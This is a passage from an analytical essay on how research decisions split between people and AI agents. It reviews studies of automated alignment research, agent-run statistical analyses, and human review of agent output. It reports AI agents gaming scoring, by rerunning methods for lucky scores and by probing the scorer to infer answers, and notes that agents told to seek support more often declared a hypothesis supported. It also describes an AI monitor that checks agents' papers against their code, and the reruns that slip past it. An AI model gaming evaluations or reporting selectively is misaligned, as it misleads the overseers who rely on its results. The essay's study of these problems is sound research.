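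The comparison somewhat favors the agents, who worked for 800 hours in total and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. But the best method also worked on math and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it, so luck and cheating probably don't explain the whole lead.

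Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of starting a team of nine agents. In one team, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, while the other team received none. The team with directions improved much faster and finished with a higher score. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

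This result supports plans that leave direction to people, but the directions may have helped only because they differed from each other. The researchers wonder whether such work needs good research taste or only variety. They ran just one team of each kind, so chance could explain part of the difference.

More detailed guidance led to worse results. In development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance and gave these to the agents. Many of the ideas were variations on one approach, and many that sounded principled failed in practice after the agents had already committed to them. Agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, from idea to plan to code to full training run, than with no workflow. Without one, they would often check a doubtful assumption with a small experiment before running a large one.

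Wen and colleagues did not confirm these patterns at full scale, and since Claude wrote the specific ideas, the patterns aren't evidence about specific ideas from human experts. They do fit Swartout and Balzer's argument that nobody can complete a specification before the work begins. They also complicate the division of labor, because dropping an approach after an early failure is a decision about which results to pursue, and the arrangement that worked best left that decision to the agents.

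### A null result at production scale

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. They chose a method that had scored 0.78 rather than the highest-scoring one. It improved the model's score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

The method depends on the strong model's own judgments about which reply is better, and on the production data these were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the judgments badly, since they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and never tried letting it reason first. So either the method does not work at that scale, or the prompting kept it from working. Proponents of the second view worry about this sort of null result, although here the researchers named the questionable choice, so a reader knows what to try next.

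The choice of small models may have had a similar effect on the main experiment. The researchers picked them partly because each training run then took less than two hours. Reinforcement learning approaches, in which a model learns from rewards, mostly failed on models this small but might work on more capable ones. The choice of model, which was the first of the eight open choices in the honesty experiment, may therefore have determined which approaches looked worth pursuing here.

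### Thirty ideas from human researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test of human guidance, which was part of the project on ten known alignment failures. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared literature survey and saw one another's scores. They could try a series of training methods, each for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

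A method's score depended on the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result on each of three to five benchmarks. For example, raising a benchmark score from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the gap. The researchers combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which involves multiplying them, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall.

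Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because their figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result.

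In the more informative comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one human idea each and let the agents choose their own approach in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The researchers then ran 21 teams on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Seven teams started from one human idea, seven from five different ones and seven from none. The teams with no human idea finished highest, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

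Distinct starting points helped Wen and colleagues' agents but not those in the later experiment. The later experiment is the better evidence because it had seven teams of each kind instead of one. Its agents also began with a literature survey that already offered a range of approaches. Starting from five different ideas made the teams' early methods more varied, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

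The instructions told the agents to implement the human idea faithfully first and then improve it, but to abandon it if another approach clearly won after a fair trial. The experiment therefore tested whether a starting point has lasting effects when agents are free to leave it. It could not show what would happen if people insisted on their own idea throughout.

Human and agent ideas may also have been too similar for the swap to matter. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both involved training a model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure to lie. As Chen and colleagues note, all the agents had read the same published research, so the comparison does not test whether human ideas help in general.

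### What people still chose

People had made the larger decisions in all 60 runs. They picked the ten failures, the models and the benchmarks, and they set the rules for an acceptable method. Before admitting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. A suggestion for a training method is closer to implementation than any of these decisions, so the null result doesn't show that human direction is unnecessary.

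The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading, and received scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third. The negative score means the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

Chen and colleagues repeated this with three larger teams working on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own team's benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winner on the measures it had not trained for, the average score hardly changed. A laboratory that used only one benchmark could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

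Choosing a benchmark is hard to classify as direction or implementation. A senior researcher who asks an agent to make a model more resistant to jailbreaks may regard the choice as a detail, and a test based on the stage of work would also assign it to the agent. But the choice can determine whether the program moves on to another problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and humans refine those methods.

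The researchers also needed a way to know what the agents had done, since nobody could rerun all 1,601 methods. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing the method, including its objective, data and settings, but no results. A monitor, another AI model, compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. The scoring system accepted only the exact version of the code that the monitor had approved. The agent could not change the paper later, so it could not invent a better reason for the method after seeing the score.

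This is stricter than Parnas and Clements's practice of writing the documents afterwards. But an accurate description of a method doesn't show which alternatives the agent passed over or how often it tried the same thing. When Chen and colleagues later scanned the agents' full records, they found cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a higher score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The paper could still match the code perfectly after such reruns.

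The project had more success with a production model than Wen and colleagues did. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released model, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent searched for a solution on the large model itself instead of transferring one from a small model. That may be why it did better, though the two projects also differed in task and method.

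### Ratings before and after the work

Isolating the effect of execution would require giving the same idea to several people and comparing their conclusions. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did part of this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a project on language models, written by either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without revealing which. The participants spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their assigned ideas and wrote short papers about them. Experts had rated the ideas as proposals in an earlier study, and 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects, also without knowing who had written the ideas.

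| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower, but with only 43 projects this reversal could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of AI ideas today.

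Si and colleagues let the participants change the details of an experiment, but not the idea's core method, and required them to record each change. Participants switched to more suitable data sets, used newer models, added measures of performance, and filled in settings and prompts that the proposal had left open. They made about as many changes per project to human ideas (2.9 on average) as to AI ideas (3.1).

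Only AI ideas had their planned human evaluation replaced. In six of the 24 projects, the participant used automatic scoring instead of having native speakers or other experts rate a model's answers, to save time and money. One proposal had excited its first reviewers partly because it involved native speakers. After the switch, a reviewer complained that without human evaluation it was hard to tell whether the method worked. When Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the scores of AI ideas still fell much further than those of human ideas. They think the fall had more to do with what reviewers could see. Readers of a proposal can assume that the method will work, whereas a finished paper has results and may have obvious gaps, such as a missing comparison with earlier methods.

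This gives the first view some support, since competent people made several changes to each plan and those changes explain little of the change in the ratings. But the rules prohibited the most consequential changes. Si and colleagues also excluded a project whose idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method, the kind of case in which execution has the most influence. And because only one person carried out each idea, nobody knows whether a second person would have reached the same conclusion.

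The study raises a more serious problem for plans in which people choose among agents' proposals. Leike thought people could recognize a good idea more easily than come up with one. In the study, experts' ratings of a proposal were mostly poor predictors of the ratings of the finished project. For AI ideas, the proposals that experts found more exciting tended to become projects they found less exciting. A senior researcher may therefore need some results before choosing a direction, and whoever produces those results will influence the choice.

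### An algorithm and its code

An older study, *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), varied both the method and the details of its execution. It examined two popular reinforcement learning algorithms, TRPO and its successor, PPO. Both repeatedly adjust a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and both try to keep each adjustment small because a large one can undo what the system has learned. TRPO explicitly limits how much the policy's behavior may change in one step. PPO replaces this limit with clipping, a simpler method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much. PPO usually performed better, and many researchers attributed this to clipping.

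But the standard code for PPO also contained nine other changes that the paper introducing it had barely mentioned or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, set the network's starting weights in a particular way and gradually reduced the size of the training steps. Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots using each algorithm, with and without changes of this kind:

| Average reward | TRPO without changes | TRPO with changes | PPO without changes | PPO with changes |
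|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison pitted PPO with the changes against TRPO without them, and PPO's reward was 501 higher on the walking task. When neither algorithm had the changes, PPO's reward was 56 lower than TRPO's. When both had them, TRPO beat PPO by 224 on the humanoid task. Engstrom and colleagues also removed clipping from PPO while keeping a tuned set of the other changes. The reward fell by 13% on the walking task and 6% on the hopping task, and did not fall on the humanoid task.

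The code details had changed what researchers believed about the algorithms. Someone deciding what to study next based on PPO's success might reasonably have chosen clipping, even though much of the advantage came from those details. Because the PPO code was public, other people could discover this, as proponents of the first view would hope. But Engstrom and colleagues published their analysis three years after PPO appeared, and they had to train at least 80 systems for each estimate.

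Chen and colleagues have since found a similar dependence in alignment research. They restricted the methods agents could use to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 6.0% of the gap with public data and 4.5% with data they created themselves. The figure rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match the output of a copy of itself, such as one that had not seen the user's opinion, and to 26.4% with no restrictions.

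The training objective therefore mattered much more than the source of the data, at least for this failure and with one run per condition. Few people would have known this beforehand. A lab that had asked its agents to fix sycophancy with ordinary training examples might have given up on the problem, even though asking for them sounds like a routine choice of method.

### Estimates and verdicts

Other experiments suggest that an agent can vary its methods a good deal without changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code and Codex each analyzed the same survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Telling the agents to believe that it does barely changed their estimates but did seem to change their methods. Claude Code included more countries and used simpler statistical models, while Codex kept roughly the same countries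 and used more elaborate models.

None of these changes in method was large enough on its own to rule out chance, but the two agents changed different things, and neither followed the pattern of choices found in human researchers opposed to immigration. We would expect this under the first view, that many defensible methods lead to about the same number.

A different instruction had a much larger effect on Claude Code. The researchers asked both agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

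The paper explains this by separating the design of an analysis from the verdict, the step that turns estimates into a yes or no. In its ordinary runs, Claude Code often wrote down a rule for the verdict in advance, such as counting the hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six estimates were negative and statistically significant. When told to look for support, it left out such a rule in 12 of 20 plans, and at least ten of those 12 runs ended in support. Only two of the nine ordinary runs without a rule ended in support, so the missing rule did not produce the verdict by itself, but it did make that verdict easier to reach.

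A senior researcher who read only the verdicts would have thought the evidence had reversed, although the estimates had barely changed. This supports Jeffrey's advice to report the strength of the evidence and leave the verdict to others. Writing the rule for the verdict is also a small task that people could keep for themselves.

Methods did matter to the verdicts, however. Fifteen common choices of method accounted for about 1% of the variation in estimates within Claude Code's runs, but 60% of the variation in its verdicts. For Codex, the figures were 22% and 26%. The same kind of choice can therefore have quite different effects in different agents, so a laboratory that tested one agent could not assume that the results applied to another.

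In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found a similar difference between beliefs and instructions in almost 5,000 agent analyses. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. But when agents were instructed to search hard for support, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than under the most skeptical framing.

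### A gap that grew over ten rounds

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, got a different result on the same immigration question. They gave each agent a short statement of belief, either for or against immigration, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round, and then chose one of its 100 models to report.

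In the first round, the two groups of agents got almost identical estimates. The gap widened over later rounds, and again when the agents chose which model to report. It ended at 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views, even after Miao and colleagues excluded reports with major errors.

Each step in this process was defensible. Measuring immigration by the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while measuring it by new arrivals tended to give positive ones, and agents with pro-immigration beliefs used arrivals more often. An agent with anti-immigration beliefs took a set of slightly negative estimates as evidence for the hypothesis. After similar results, an agent with pro-immigration beliefs suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates, and planned to control for them next. This resembles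 the choice of a follow-up in the honesty experiment.

The two immigration experiments are less contradictory than they look, because they differ in several ways. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, whereas *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* compared agents with one belief to agents with none. Miao and colleagues also measured the one estimate each agent chose to report, while the other paper averaged all the estimates an agent produced, which would hide any bias in the final selection. The two experiments also used different models. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* reports a result closer to that of Miao and colleagues, since the framing of a data set changed agents' numerical estimates as well as their conclusions.

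Of these experiments, the ten rounds most resemble a research program, because the results of each round shaped the next. A lean produced drift, as in the 100-choice model, and somebody who checked only the first round would have found no sign of it. But the agents had assigned beliefs, and the process took about 15 minutes on one data set, with no senior researcher to correct it.

### Which choices changed the result

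Some choices that look like direction and some that look like implementation changed the results of these experiments. Among the first kind, the benchmarks mattered a great deal, but the source of the first idea made no clear difference. Among the second, the training objective and the PPO code details mattered, but the source of the training data had little effect on sycophancy. The details that Si and colleagues' participants changed explained little of the fall in ratings. Stated beliefs had no visible effect on estimates in one experiment and a growing effect in another.

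Several of the influential choices determined what would count as success, including the benchmarks for the training methods and the rule for a verdict on the immigration hypothesis. A project has few such choices, and people can make them before an agent starts. This fits the argument by Bowkis and colleagues that tasks with clear criteria for success are easier to supervise. A laboratory that reserved only these choices for people would protect itself against some of the largest effects found here.

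It would still have missed the PPO code details and the limits on training for sycophancy. Those choices didn't look important, and researchers discovered that they mattered only by changing them and rerunning the experiments. AI agents have made this cheap for some kinds of research. Miao and colleagues mapped more than 4,000 acceptable analyses of the immigration data for about $100. Alignment experiments that need new training runs cost more, and Wen and colleagues' search for just one good method cost about $18,000.

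## Records of who decides and studies of review

In the experiments, researchers decided in advance which decisions people would make and which they would leave to agents. Records of ordinary work show how people and agents divide decisions when nobody assigns the roles. AI companies hold most of these records, and several published counts in 2026.

### How a model sorted the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports the largest count, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

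To protect users' privacy, a model did the counting, in three steps:

1. It read the record of a session and listed every meaningful decision.
2. It labeled each decision as planning or execution. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution covered which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run.
3. It credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

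The gap between 70% and 20% is a real finding, because people could have made the same share of both kinds of decision. But Anthropic defined every decision as one kind or the other, so the gap can't show that decisions naturally come in two kinds.

Moving the line would also change the figures. Suppose a session on honesty training contains 10 planning decisions, seven of them made by the user, and 40 execution decisions, eight of them made by the user, which matches the averages. Suppose also that five of the agent's execution decisions were about the wording of the test prompts. The model might well label these as execution because the agent wrote the prompts into a file along with the rest of the code. Somebody who thought the prompts settle what "deceptive" means would label them as planning, and would find that the user had made only 7 of 15 planning decisions in the same session, or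 47% instead of 70%.

The count probably misses some of the agent's choices. If an agent runs three repeats out of habit and never mentions the number, the model has little basis for listing that choice. An agent and a person can also both shape a decision. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts approved methods that their agents favored because of a coin flip. Crediting those decisions to the analysts would reflect their formal authority but largely misstate who had real authority.

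Even taken at face value, the figures show that Claude made about three in ten planning decisions. People checked in least often in the sessions where Claude had the most say over what to do. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

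Some of the results favor the first view. Each instruction from users whom the model rated as experts at their task led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. By the strictest measure of success, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions by people rated intermediate or higher. A person who understands the problem can apparently hand over a lot of the execution and still get what they wanted. But the strictest measure required evidence such as passing tests or saved code. Two sessions could both have met it even if evasive answers were counted as honest in one and deceptive in the other.

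Most of the sessions were ordinary software work, and Anthropic left out runs with no person taking part, which it says are a substantial share of all activity. Automated alignment research would probably consist mainly of such runs. Anthropic also acknowledges that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard for checking the model's labels. If so, the count is hard to verify. Review would also be difficult, because a busy senior researcher is unlikely to work out who decided what if people struggle to do so when it is their only task.

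### Goals without methods

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June 2026, claims that the company's staff still need to supply the goal in engineering work but no longer need to supply the method. In research, it says, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing goals.

In one of its examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, finishing in about two hours what would normally take two or three days. The engineer had no reason to care how Claude searched, because the fix could be tested by checking whether the crashes stopped, whereas the honesty experiment has no such test.

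By May 2026, Claude was succeeding in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done the task without needing correction. Anthropic also reports that staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less often. This may be because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because people look less closely, and correction rates alone can't distinguish the two. In the 100-choice model, looking less closely would lower k, the fraction of the drift that the senior removes.

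### The 129 detours

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It searched sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a direction that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose what to do next. A separate Claude, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

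Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of 129 moments. Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so in 64%. The difference of about 17 moments suggests a real improvement but isn't enough to measure it precisely.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so neither figure shows that the model had better judgment than the researchers. If a driver has just taken a wrong turn, a passenger who picks another road at random has a good chance of doing better. Anthropic calls the human choice a yardstick for comparing models and says the test is not a like-for-like comparison.

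A footnote describes the opposite selection, 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In these, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which makes it unlikely that it simply favored other Claudes. As a rough estimate for research as a whole, if a tenth of all moments were detours and the rest were strong moves, the judge would prefer the models' suggestions 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of the time. It would prefer them half the time only if detours made up more than two thirds of all moments. Real sessions also contain many moves that are neither strong nor bad, so the true figure could be quite different.

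Hindsight may have affected both tests. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to imagine the result of the model's proposal, because nobody had carried it out. An untested idea looks better when the alternative is known to have failed, and worse when it is known to have succeeded.

*When AI builds itself* distinguishes between goals and methods, but its reason for running the test weakens that distinction. It describes the day-to-day work of research as "largely a chain of these next-step decisions". If so, a senior researcher can't set a program's direction once at the start, because hundreds of small decisions about what to try next also shape it.

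According to the same essay, people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. A person can make the first judgment before an agent starts work. The other two come up during the work, and someone who was not following it would have to rely on the agent's account. The essay nevertheless puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. That may be accurate as a measure of time, but deciding that an approach is a dead end takes very little time and can end a project.

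### What the companies' figures have in common

Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 are compatible with Anthropic's, although they seem to conflict. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into use in May 2026. The 88% figure measures how many changes involved a person, while the 80% figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote. If Claude writes 95 lines of a 100-line change and an engineer corrects the other five, the change needed a person even though Claude wrote almost all of it.

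"Steer or contribute" is also a broad category that could cover both an engineer who redesigned the whole change and one who told the agent to use a different file name. The 88% figure therefore measures how often people took part, but not how much they decided. OpenAI's count of tasks in which people intervened at least once has the same weakness.

All of these companies were reporting on their own products. Anthropic also used its own models to sort the decisions and judge the next steps. Its commercial interests could favor either result, since customers may be reassured to hear that people decide what to build and impressed to hear that Claude's judgment is improving. Anthropic published the unflattering result on the 127 strong moves, and DeepMind presented its figure while reporting no significant speed-up in its AI progress. But each company chose what to count, and outsiders can't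 check counts made from private sessions. Outsiders could test the method of sorting decisions on SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions with coding agents from which Anthropic took its published examples.

### Whether judging proposals is a separate skill

People can keep the direction of research and leave the rest to agents only if someone can choose a good project without carrying it out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether AI models can do this. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently and clearly preferred one to the other. A model is right if it picks the proposal the researcher preferred.

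Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the strongest models at carrying out tasks as agents. This is fairly good evidence that an AI model can be good at carrying out tasks without being good at matching researchers' preferences.

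The gap may be smaller than it looks. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Baig and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the researchers had been told to ignore. On the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

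The benchmark also assumes part of the separation it might seem to test. Researchers gave one score for a proposal's problem, question and intended result, and another for its approach. Their instructions were not to penalize a proposal for using the wrong model or data set, on the grounds that such problems are minor and can be fixed during execution. But the model and the source of the training data are the first two open choices in the honesty experiment, and the choice of small models may have kept the agents of Wen and colleagues from seeing that reinforcement learning could work. If a project's value depends on choices like these, a score that ignores them does not measure that value.

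People were not very consistent judges either. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only after discussion and only when the rater reported strong confidence. It rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences in the final benchmark, so a model's score depends a good deal on that person's taste.

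The transcripts of the discussions suggest where taste comes from. Researchers most often disagreed because they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations (23% of disagreements). In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and in 17%, one of them had misread the proposal. Weighing importance may not require any bench work, but expectations about which techniques work come largely from experiments, one's own or other people's. A senior researcher who leaves all the implementation to agents might therefore still judge importance well but get worse at predicting which techniques will work, much as the Japanese interviewee said of laboratory heads who had left the bench.

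### Time to read what agents write

The first view depends on review, which requires somebody to read the work. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported that by August 2026, the agents employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. They estimated that even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

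Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, estimates by department how long it would take to read a week of agents' output at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, where the output is more than six million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of it.

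Nobody needs to read all of this output, since much of it is probably routine code and progress messages. Jim, the head of the moth laboratory, didn't read every page of his researchers' notebooks either. Reading 9% could be enough if it included the important parts, but agents give people little help in finding them. One engineer in the study complained that agents ask for trivial things with the same urgency as important ones. If an agent asks about a file name and about the treatment of evasive answers in the same tone, a tired reader may approve both.

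Companies also have a reason to spend less time on review. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for people, so a manager who wants faster results may see those people as the obstacle.

Anthropic has responded partly by automating the checks. An automated reviewer reads every proposed change to its code before the change goes into use. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Employees have also built tools to see what agents are doing and set agents to review one another. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the employment study, reports that managing agents grew from 10% to 22% of employees' work.

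The same summary contains the best evidence that this works. People at Anthropic deleted or reversed code written by agents about as often as code written by people. If agents were making many more mistakes than engineers, people should have had to undo more of the agents' code. However, people undo only code they have found fault with. Code that drops every odd transcript runs without errors, so it would stay in place and count as a success.

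### Flaws that reviewers missed

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Each task had written requirements and automatic checks, and participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the checks but broke one of the requirements.

Participants handed in the faulty code in 43 of 71 cases (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to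 51%.

In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. People fixed a hidden defect 12 times out of 24 when it came in the next task, but only 1 time out of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but an obvious failure seems to make people careful only briefly. A senior researcher whose agents rarely fail obviously would get few reminders to be careful.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a think-aloud study of 20 professionals by Qianou Ma and colleagues, comes closer to research. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, working with an agent that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a stand-in, such as a rule that marks employees with certain work patterns as likely leavers.

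Left to itself, the agent would typically invent such a rule and then train a model to predict the result from the same information the rule used, an error called label leakage. If the rule marks people who attend few meetings as leavers, a model given everyone's meeting counts will predict "leavers" almost perfectly, but it has learned only the rule. The accuracy of such models was typically above 90%, but it was meaningless as a measure of how well they could predict real outcomes.

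Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had this error. None of the 11 people noticed it, though four of them counted as experts in data science. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, but their work was no better. Those who understood their own analysis well had finished, on average, less than half as much of the task as those who didn't. The time limit accounts for part of this, since job applicants originally had several days for the same task. But a researcher who supervises many agents may have no more than 30 minutes for each.

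Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from users' expectations. The users thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions, and users could not report failures they had never discovered.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research and write it up. They looked for unsuitable benchmarks, data leakage, misused performance metrics, and results selected after the fact. These flaws were far easier to detect with access to the logs and code than from the finished paper alone.

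If a system tries ten versions of an experiment and selects the best one to report, the paper may describe that version quite accurately, but only the log shows the other nine. The papers that the monitor approved for Chen and colleagues' agents were accurate in this way. A senior researcher who reads summaries is in the same position as someone who has only the paper. But the logs make up much of the material that people at Anthropic would need 424 hours a week to read, so in practice another model would have to read most of them.

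### Noticing a choice that breaks no rule

Almost all the flaws in these studies were errors. The Python code broke a written requirement, and label leakage violates a basic rule of statistics. A reviewer can find an error by comparing the work with a standard. But a defensible choice meets the standard, so the reviewer has to think of an alternative and ask whether it would have changed the result.

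The attrition task also contained choices of this kind. A participant could define likely leavers by a fall in working hours or by a shrinking circle of contacts, and the two rules might pick out different employees. Ma and colleagues graded whether a participant's rule was reasonable and whether it leaked into the predictions. They did not measure whether participants realized that another reasonable rule would have produced a different model. Dissanayake and colleagues measured only whether people fixed defects. The rates at which people miss errors therefore don't estimate how often they overlook choices.

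People probably overlook unmentioned choices even more often, since a choice breaks nothing, but this may not be true of choices in plain view. In a second part of the think-aloud study, participants reviewed a plan and a finished analysis without any AI help. One of the planted flaws was a decision to leave out everyone who had not adopted the software under study, and 70% of participants objected to it. Most of the other flaws that the text stated openly also drew objections from more than half of them. But participants rarely checked the text against the numbers, and nobody noticed that it discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the actual correlation was −0.005, practically zero.

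The method that Anthropic applied to the 400,000 sessions, in which a model lists the decisions in a session and identifies who made each one, could also be used to give that list to the person in charge. In the example with 50 decisions, the agent made 35. If each took one line, a senior researcher could read those 35 in a few minutes, whereas the full output of a typical session, about four turns of 2,400 words each, would take more than half an hour. The list would include the decision to drop nine transcripts, and people are fairly good at objecting to decisions they see written down.

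The list would leave out whatever the model did not recognize as a decision. If the same model did the research, it might omit the choices it makes by habit, which are the most likely to lean the same way in every project. A model from a different company might catch more of them, and so might a person who compared the lists with the full logs for a few randomly chosen sessions.
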